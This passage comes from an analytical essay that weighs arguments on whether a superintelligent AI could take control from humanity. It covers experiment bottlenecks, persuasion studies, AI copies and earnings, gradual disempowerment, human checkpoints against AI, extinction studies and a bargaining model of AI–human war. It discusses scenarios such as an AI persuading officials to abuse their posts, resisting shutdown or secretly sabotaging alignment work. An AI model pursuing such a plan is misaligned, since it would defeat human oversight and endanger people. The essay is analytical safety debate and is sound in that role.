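Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that the answer is sometimes already in old data, and that a little thought sometimes reveals a faster test. They also suggest that an AI could replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time, and all 25 can run at once. This works only if the tests fail independently, so running more of them doesn't help if they all use the same contaminated ingredient.

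An AI could also combine many questions in one messy experiment and untangle the results by thinking, which takes a very fast mind little time. Or it could skip the test and build something that works whichever of its guesses is right. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which carried two clock programs, one with Einstein's corrections and one without.

They also cite the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, so they reduced d by working on the bottleneck. But the project still took thirteen years, and the quick finish depended on machines that somebody first had to develop.

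One argument that thinking can replace experiments uses Einstein's general relativity as its example. According to this argument, the theory waited eight years for a test on new data, the eclipse of 1919, but careful thinkers didn't need to wait because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The wait was actually less than four years, since Einstein finished the theory in 1915. Eight years is the time since 1911, when he first predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight and got half the right value. He corrected that error by further thinking, which supports the argument. Mercury's orbit is also a good example of old data containing an answer nobody had recognised. But the discrepancy is only 43 seconds of arc per century, about a hundredth of a degree, and Einstein could use it only because astronomers had spent generations measuring the planet's position. A superintelligence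 would likewise inherit everything people have measured, and could probably get much more out of it than we have, but it would have fewer measurements to draw on for a device unlike anything people have built.

### What thinking cannot supply

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, makes the opposite case. He says a million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket much faster than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. When a reader answered that a powerful enough computer could simulate the launch, Lee replied that nobody will ever simulate a rocket atom by atom. Every simulation therefore has to simplify, and the only way to find out whether the simplifications are safe is to compare the simulation with a real test. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specification, so the real rocket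 would differ from the simulated one.

Another reader pointed out that engineers use past data to get new skyscraper designs right the first time, without putting up prototypes to see whether they fall down. The reader also asked why, if better planning can reduce the number of tests to one, it could never reduce it to zero.

Both sides are right about different technologies. Skyscrapers work the first time because steel and concrete have a long record of tests and failures, and a new tower mostly stays within the range that record covers. An AI could do the same with familiar technology, probably better than we can. An unknown technology is further from the record, so a simulation is more likely to miss something important, as it did with the evolved oscillators. The reader's best point is that an AI wouldn't need to eliminate tests. It would only need to keep them few and quick enough to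 stay ahead of people.

Some questions require at least one experiment, however intelligent the person asking. Reginald Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, mentions results by the computer scientist Judea Pearl on what observation can reveal about causes. Suppose that people with more of some protein in their blood are more often ill. The protein might cause the illness, or the illness might raise the protein. If x is the protein level and y is the illness, the first account gives the data a probability of P(x)P(y|x) and the second gives P(y)P(x|y). These are always equal, so without other information, observing even an infinite number of patients could not settle which account is right. Changing the protein level and watching what happens could. Raye says that a superintelligence sealed in a room with all of humanity's data would reach a limit, and would have to leave the room and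 intervene to get past it.

In practice, other information is usually available. If the protein rises years before anyone falls ill, the illness probably didn't cause the rise. A superintelligence would be very good at finding clues like that, and would need an intervention only where those clues weren't enough. Raye also argues that rival theories can fit any finite set of data equally well, as the competing interpretations of quantum mechanics do. This is much less of an obstacle in engineering, because if two theories make all the same predictions, an engineer can use either one to predict whether a machine will work.

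### Skills that need practice

Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems could not even become superintelligent by thinking in isolation. He thinks nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data that practice would require. They have plenty of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but very few step-by-step records of people doing it. He compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself.

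Reed also doubts that simulation could fill the gap, because an AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is any good. He gives the example of SWE-bench, a test in which AI models fix faults in real software. Its maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An AI improving itself against such tests might appear to be approaching superintelligence while mostly learning to pass them. Some data, such as what customers will pay for a new product, also doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product.

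AI's abilities in late 2026 are fairly consistent with this. It has been strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Reed is less convincing when he says that an AI isolated in a data centre couldn't develop a general ability to learn new skills quickly. Human brains evolved without any practice at chemistry, and people still learned it. They learned it by spending a long time in laboratories, though, so even a very fast learner would need some practice.

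If Reed is right, an AI will have worked throughout the economy before it becomes superintelligent. He calls this great news because the process would take time and people would see it happening. But an AI with that much practice would also know more about the physical world, which would make it harder to catch out.

Sarah Constantin writes in *Rethinking AI* that she has given up most of her earlier scepticism and now expects the industry to build minds as complete as ours. But she still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it, and that an AI trained only on digital data will not invent molecular nanotechnology. She offers to bet that no drug will enter clinical trials without some test in a laboratory dish before animal testing. She might win even if the dish test had become scientifically unnecessary, because being less cautious would be expensive for a drug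 company and regulators want evidence too.

### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking how much a given task would benefit from more intelligence, and what else the task needs. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, which is how much output you gain from one more unit of something. For example, an air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much.

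He argues that progress depends not only on intelligence but also on factors such as the speed of the outside world, the available data, how chaotic a system is, human cooperation and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them do drastically better, unless they used it to get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

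In other areas he thinks the returns are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. The gene-editing method CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes in general. For much of that time, researchers lacked the idea. Cases like this are good evidence that experiments are not always the bottleneck, although nobody counts the ideas that looked just as promising and failed in the laboratory.

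Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He concludes that the physical world would hold this AI back at first, but that it would gradually find ways round many of the limits. It might, for instance, replace slow animal experiments with faster ones on cells. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he gives no reason why AI would stop near the level of the best humans. Amodei does argue in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine. This argument assumes much of what is in dispute, and would be more convincing with measurements of how far better judgement reduces the number of experiments needed.

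### How well AI chooses experiments

One such measurement now exists, at least for experiments on computers. *TasteVal* (Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently AI models and human experts choose experiments in AI research. It used eight tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model under test described each experiment but wrote no code. A separate AI model carried out the experiment and reported the result, and the model under test then decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics chip, running one experiment at a time.

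Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions as the models, and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model would have a multiplier of 2. In the bottleneck formula, the multiplier divides P and does not change s. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

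The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the trend continued for another 22 months, a year of experiments would shrink to about a day. The trend is unlikely to continue that far in most fields, because even a perfect researcher has to run the last experiment. The quality of the final results has also improved much more slowly than the efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

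A second test measured almost directly whether thinking can replace experiments. Models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. Simply guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on the researchers' scale. Repeating some experiments with different random starting points showed that an error of about 0.21 is unavoidable. AI models have closed about half of the gap between those two errors.

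These results suggest that better judgement reduces the need for experiments, and that AI's judgement is improving quickly. But the tasks were favourable, because scoring usually took less than ten minutes and contained little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks that could be chance. The models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

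None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the result reflects the tasks as much as the models. AI has done worse at more open-ended research. R&D World describes a trial in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to produce research papers. They ran experiments competently but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers received reject and strong-reject scores.

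According to the essay *Research is exploration*, a feel for good experiments comes from having seen many of them, directly or through textbooks, and it goes out of date as research moves on. If so, a superintelligence entering an unknown field would start with worse judgement about experiments than it had in AI research, and would have to use some of its early experiments to improve that judgement.

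### Laboratories and robots

Physical experiments also need somebody to carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied how far good advice makes up for missing laboratory skills. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through a set of biology tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group.

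The AI group did tend to get further through the intermediate steps. A combined analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty was in manual technique. The models are now old, and beginners are the hardest people to help. Experienced technicians would be much better at carrying out an AI's instructions. The trial therefore shows that knowing a procedure can be a long way from being able to carry it out, but not how big the gap would be for a superintelligence with good staff or equipment.

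Robots could eventually close that gap. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of loose bins on working Mercedes-Benz production lines and put them into containers in the right order, succeeding 96% of the time. DeepMind did not say how many attempts this covered or how fast the robot worked. A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time would complete a 20-step job only about 44% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes.

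DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, including pipetting liquids, which is a large part of the manual work in a biology laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, compared with the previous model, success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0 to 52%. Speed rose by only 20 to 30%. Easing the bottleneck depends on speed as well as reliability, and arms and motors do not get faster as quickly as software does.

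General-purpose language models are learning to control robots too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, now tests them by having them control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained for the movements. So the limits of robotics are no longer a good reason to think that AI will stay out of the physical world for long. But as of late 2026, robots are still far from being able to run a laboratory that does varied work, or build a factory, without human help.

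### Delays an AI could avoid

People often estimate how long a superintelligence would need from how long similar projects take now, and medicine is the usual example. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last large test before approval, of a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The slow part is still to come, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

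The disease itself accounts for some of those years. If a decline takes a year to show up, nobody can tell in a week whether a drug slows it. But the trial also has to recruit patients, satisfy ethics committees and wait for a regulator to read the results. Amodei thinks the bureaucracy around clinical trials adds a good deal of unnecessary time. An AI that did not care about the law or anyone's safety could skip the bureaucracy, and an AI that wanted a new material or machine would not need a clinical trial. Drug approval is therefore a poor guide to how long a takeover technology would take to develop.

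The remaining delays come from natural processes. Amodei notes that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, with no obvious way to speed it up, and that animal experiments can take months. An AI can look for a different experiment that answers the same question sooner, but that experiment will also take some minimum amount of time.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking, three years of waiting for people and permits, and two years of waiting for experiments to run. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast finishes the thinking in under two days. If it also avoids all the human delays, the project takes two years. If it chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, as Opus 5.5 did on computer tasks, the two years become about ten months. To finish in a few weeks, it would need a much better way of doing the experiments,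 and whether one exists depends on the technology.

Ten months would be very fast by human standards, but long enough for people to notice and react. How much this protects them depends on whether they would see a reason to react. An AI that people already trusted to run laboratories could do much of the work openly, probably with human workers doing some of it, and would lose little by waiting.

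## Taking control without weapons

An AI that had to wait months for its experiments could spend the time gaining power in ordinary ways. It could persuade people, earn money, hire staff, run more copies of itself, and take on more of the work that firms and governments rely on. None of this harms anyone at first, and people already do all of it except copy themselves. But each route depends at some point on people's cooperation, so each can fail.

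### Persuasion

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued in interviews that an AI could take control through persuasion alone, because it could talk people into operating machinery that it couldn't operate itself. He has compared a superintelligence dealing with us to an adult bribing a three-year-old with sweets. That comparison is partly about buying cooperation, but experiments can begin to test his claim about persuasion.

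A superintelligence that can persuade people gains the use of whatever power they have, from a vote to the keys to a building, but it needs people who will listen. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Extra training raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both seemed likely to matter more than making models larger or tailoring arguments to the listener. The same methods also made the models less accurate.

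A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Of the participants who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something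 non-political, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion depended on how many checkable claims a conversation contained, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. So today's AI doesn't seem to have found any secret of human psychology. A superintelligence might find one, but these results are no evidence that it would. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

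These experiments paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant, and after four weeks they secretly instructed some copies to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the stealth persuasion would have produced a shift of about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation a shift of about 21.

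Part of the problem was that the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about economics. But even users who heard the argument shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a long discussion. They also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than other users did, and were less willing to recommend it.

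Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the AI's effects on opinions and actions were uncorrelated, so its success at changing opinions is a poor guide to whether it can get people to act.

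All this counts against the idea that an AI could quietly persuade a whole population. To take control, though, it might need to persuade only a few people in important positions, some of whom already talk to AI for much of the working day. The difficulty depends on how many must agree. Suppose an AI has a 3% chance of persuading any given official to seriously abuse their position. If it approaches 100 officials and needs only one, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, but about 97 would refuse and might tell somebody. If it needs five particular officials, then even with a 50% chance for each, the chance that all five agree is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Both calculations assume that the officials decide independently.

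So Hinton's claim is plausible where one person can do great damage alone, and less plausible where several people have to approve. A superintelligence might have much better odds than these. But no one in the experiments was asked to do something they thought was seriously wrong, so we can't tell from the results how good its odds would be.

### Money and employees

To earn money, an AI needs something to sell and a way to keep what it earns. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky suggests research and trading on financial markets. AI could probably do well at both, but what it earns at work today belongs to its owner, and a court can freeze an account. Trading profits depend largely on knowing something other traders don't, and those traders will have AI too.

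The law could make ownership easier for AIs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper about AI-run corporations it calls A-corps, considers the objection that these corporations might leave AIs in control of much of the economy. It answers that people would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That protects people as long as votes decide policy, but wealthy companies already influence policy often.

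An AI with money can hire people to do physical work and sign contracts. Karnofsky imagines AIs also promising people, perhaps sincerely, that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better, which is roughly how Cortés kept his allies. But nobody could make an AI keep such a promise once it had won. In Hong and colleagues' trial, beginners with AI advice did no better at the core laboratory tasks than beginners without it, so an AI would need experienced staff, who are more likely to understand what the work is for and to object.

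### A population of copies

In his main argument, Karnofsky supposes that a great many AIs, each only about as capable as a person working remotely, act together against humanity. He leaves aside why they would want to. The argument doesn't require them to be unusually good at persuading or trading.

His estimate of their number depends on how much more it costs to train an AI than to run it. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained the system could then run copies of it for a total of

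10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year is about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so that is roughly 300 million copies working for a year. This is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If an employee works 2,000 hours a year and a copy works all 8,760 hours in the year, 300 million copies do the work of about 1.3 billion people. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

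Karnofsky wrote this in 2022, and only some of his assumptions have held up. AI still can't do everything a remote worker can, as the rejected research papers from AI agents showed. He was right that AI would be cheap, at least for some work. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of experiment planning, an average AI run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert.

The training figure may be much too high. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would need about 30 million years to perform 10³⁰. Finishing within a year would take about 30 million such chips running at full speed, far more than anyone has used to train one model. If human-level AI came from a training run a thousand times smaller, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies, roughly the workforce of a very large company. Models that reason at length before answering also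 use more computing power, which would lower the number further. But AI companies could also run copies on computers they didn't use for training, such as the chips that now serve the hundreds of millions of people who talk to chatbots every week.

The assumption about coordination is the hardest to verify. One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep each other in balance. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs share goals that people don't and are willing to cooperate. That is true, but whether they would do so is the point in dispute. AIs from competing companies may have different goals, and people could use some of them to check the others. Copies of a single model are more worrying, because a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.

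He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. In his scenario, the AIs' large numbers help them gain wealth and do research, but they finally overpower people with military technology and equipment.

### Losing influence without a plot

An AI can become indispensable without planning to. If it does a job better or more cheaply than a person, employers will give it the work. As it takes over more work, it also makes more of the decisions, and an organisation that has let its experienced staff go can't easily go back to working without AI. But a hospital that can't function without AI may still be able to change suppliers, in which case no particular AI has power over it.

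Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence as AI takes over human work, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. People influence society partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because others need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work, people are no longer needed in most of these roles, and their votes and purchases lose influence too.

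In the economy, people lose their wages and their part in decisions. In politics, the nearest precedent is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on revenue from something like oil. Such a government depends less on taxing its citizens and tends to be less answerable to them, and the same could be true of a government that lived on revenue from AI. In culture, beliefs that made their followers unproductive have until now tended to die out as those followers became poorer. If AI produces both the goods and most of the culture, that check disappears.

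Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. For instance, companies that grow rich from AI can pay for political influence, and new laws can then help them replace workers faster. People might at first suffer only relative disempowerment, in which their share of power shrinks while they grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer be sure of meeting their basic needs.

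*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way of getting it back. Relying on AI is not enough to meet that standard. A country that lets AI write its budget, but could vote to stop, is still in control.

There is some evidence that individuals give up their judgement to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might end up with distorted beliefs, or with values or actions that were not really their own. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the potential for disempowerment grew over time, and users rated such conversations more highly than others. The ratings fit the theory, because a company that builds what its customers like could unintentionally make the problem worse.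 However, the study looked at individual users, and doesn't show that a whole society could lose the ability to change its laws.

### Power for a few, or for nobody

The most detailed criticism is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. He accepts that most people could lose power this way, but not that everyone would. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AIs earned wages, companies could keep adding AIs until competition pushed wages down to the cost of running an AI. This is also a problem for Karnofsky's scenario, because being easy to copy would make AIs numerous but also make each one's labour cheap.

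Governments could also tax AI income. If AIs earned 80% of all income and paid half of it in tax that went to people, people would still have 60%. They would still be the customers for culture, which would give them some say over what AI produces. Davidson finds it hard to see how national leaders and the heads of AI companies would lose power if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that total disempowerment, in a world where AIs do what their makers intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

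He is probably right that power for a few is the more likely result, though most people might not notice the difference between that and a takeover by AI. But the economic argument depends on institutions. Shares and taxes are worth something only while courts and tax offices enforce them, and by this stage AI would be doing much of that work. Ownership would protect the owners if AI did the work faithfully, but even slight unfaithfulness could wear that protection away.

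Davidson doubts that a slight misalignment would last, because millions of AIs would be working on the problem for years. If they made no progress, they would be secretly sabotaging the work, which is the more familiar danger of AIs that seek power. Still, when he tried to build the strongest case for the theory, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In that version, people come to accept AIs spending some resources on their own projects. Those who object use AI less and own a shrinking share of the economy, so their opinion counts for less each year.

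He also points out that a slow process leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people would respond, perhaps violently. He complains that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, though people have often organised to resist or redirect new technologies. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

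Billions of people seem unlikely to give up their influence quietly, but resistance works partly because others depend on the people resisting, and AI removes that dependence. A strike is powerful when an employer needs the strikers, and it loses most of its force once machines can do their jobs. Opposition therefore has a better chance early on, though fewer people feel the need for it then.

### Dependence on people

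AI also depends on people to generate its electricity, make its chips, and build and repair its data centres. Swoboda and colleagues discuss an argument by Blake Richards and three co-authors that this dependence would protect us. Richards and his co-authors say a superintelligence would recognise that it needs humanity, much as humans need the plants that produce oxygen, so it would try to preserve us. They say it could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to stop before building one.

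This is part of what Swoboda and colleagues call the checkpoints argument. They list five points at which people could intervene: deciding whether to build a superintelligence, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving the superintelligence access to weapons of mass destruction, and shutting it down if it becomes a threat. According to the argument, people can prevent the disaster if they can stop the process at any one of these points.

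They doubt that the last four checkpoints would help much once a superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets, shape public opinion, and break into systems it wasn't meant to use. It would also expect people to try to shut it down, and they might hesitate if power grids and banks relied on it. They think the first checkpoint is more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system before building it and then agree not to build it. New abilities in AI models have often surprised their developers. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no leading company paused.

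Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that exceeds humans at planning and persuasion will find ways round many obstacles, but while skill at finance can help it buy a power station, that skill won't keep the station running. Somebody has to replace worn parts, and robots in late 2026 can't do such varied work without human help. Until they can, an AI that killed everyone, or lost everyone's cooperation, would soon stop working, which is a strong reason for it not to attack early.

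An AI's dependence on human workers is a much weaker reason to think that people would stay in charge than to think that some would survive. We depend on plants for oxygen without giving them any power over us. An AI that needed technicians could pay them or reach a settlement with their governments, and it would need far fewer than eight billion people. Dependence therefore gives some people a fairly good chance of surviving for as long as it lasts, but it gives them power only if they can withhold their work together.

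How long AI continues to need human workers depends more on people than on the AI, at least at first. Companies will automate mines, chip factories and repair work because it saves money, and none of them has to decide to automate the whole economy. To keep this check on AI, governments would have to choose in advance which essential work must still require people, and pay the extra cost even while AI seemed to be behaving well.

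## The costs and errors of using force

If people refuse to cooperate with an AI, it could still try force. But critics of takeover scenarios argue that force is wasteful and easy to get wrong, even for a very intelligent attacker.

War destroys things the attacker could have used. Until machines can run the economy alone, it would also kill people an AI needs to keep power stations and chip factories working. The philosopher Simon Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that data centres may be located inside cities, so people could hardly attack the AI without killing one another. But an AI that attacked those cities might also destroy its own computers.

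An attack would also reveal the AI behind it. People who had argued for years about whether the AI was dangerous would stop arguing, and could start cutting cables and shutting down power. How well they did this would depend on preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants responded to a robot insurgency. The participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could keep working under attack, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

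An AI can't rehearse a war against humanity the way it can practise breaking into a computer. It would have to guess how governments and soldiers would react, and a simulation would contain only the reactions it had thought of. Goldstein notes that there has never been a war between people and AI, and that AI systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Even experienced governments misjudge their chances, as the United States did when it backed the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Unlike the United States, an AI might not survive such a mistake.

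A plan may also need equipment that doesn't exist yet. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) that this gives people time to stop the plan, however brilliant it is. He also points out that intelligence doesn't make anyone invulnerable, since snakes, despite their tiny brains, bite about 5 million people a year and kill about 100,000 of them.

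### How hard it would be to kill everyone

An attack that killed most people could still leave enemies behind. In 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

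"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a 2025 RAND report, examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. It could not rule out extinction through engineered disease or through deliberate heating of the planet far beyond ordinary climate change, but it judged that either would be immensely challenging and that neither could happen by accident.

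Killing everyone by force would be difficult, largely because there are so many people. If a disaster killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, 800,000 would still be alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To prevent that, the attacker would have to reach small groups that had isolated themselves, after the roads, networks and factories it used had begun to fail.

Vermeer's team concluded that, to succeed, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human support. They thought somebody might plausibly create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. The first requirement applies only to deliberate killing, not to deaths as a by-product.

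In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that an advanced AI need not limit itself to three methods people already know. It also argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.013% of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country then surrendered. The figure leaves out the soldiers who had died in the preceding days. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted.

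RAND's conclusions are useful evidence about extinction by known means, but the Observatory is right that they provide little evidence about takeover. The Rotterdam example also has a less gloomy side. The Dutch commanders surrendered because they feared more bombing if they fought on and expected most people to live if they stopped. Their surrender was a kind of bargain that also spared the Germans further fighting.

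### A range of deals better than war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why such bargains don't replace war altogether. Wars are costly, so both sides would be better off if they agreed on the likely result beforehand and skipped the fighting. Fearon argued that a leader's expectation of gain isn't enough to explain a war, and that one must also explain why the two sides couldn't find a settlement they both preferred.

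Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over a prize worth 1, such as control of the world's resources. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The AI wins with probability p, and the war also causes losses of a for the AI and h for humans, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, the AI gets p − a from fighting, and humans get 1 − p − h.

Now suppose they agree that humans keep a share x and the AI takes the rest. Humans do better than they would by fighting if x is more than 1 − p − h. The AI does better if 1 − x is more than p − a, which means that x must be less than 1 − p + a. Both sides therefore prefer peace when

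1 − p − h < x < 1 − p + a.

This is the bargaining range. Its width is a + h, the total cost of the war, so as long as war is costly, some acceptable settlement exists whatever the odds (Game Theory 101, *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War*).

If the AI has a 90% chance of winning and each side would lose 0.05 of what is at stake by fighting, the AI expects 0.85 from a war and humans expect 0.05. Any deal that gives humans between 0.05 and 0.15 is better for both. At 0.10, each side is 0.05 better off than it would expect to be after a war.

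The calculation treats a 90% chance of winning everything as equal to a guaranteed 90%. People who thought that losing meant extinction would probably give up a lot for certainty, so they might accept less than 0.05. That makes a settlement easier to reach, but only because people would accept worse terms.

The terms also get worse as the AI gets stronger, because it is more likely to win and loses less by fighting:

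| AI's chance of winning (p) | Cost of war to the AI (a) | Largest share it would leave to humans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

As p approaches 1 and a approaches 0, the upper limit falls towards zero. A range still exists, but nothing in it is worth much to people. For this reason, Goldstein applies Fearon's model only to AIs of roughly human power. He says such models don't apply to humans stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. The critique of force is therefore a much better argument about the first dangerous AIs than about a mature superintelligence.

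### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for war between rational opponents. One is that each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. The other is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal it would later want to break. He also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but thinks one side can usually compensate the other with something else. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are commitment problems too.

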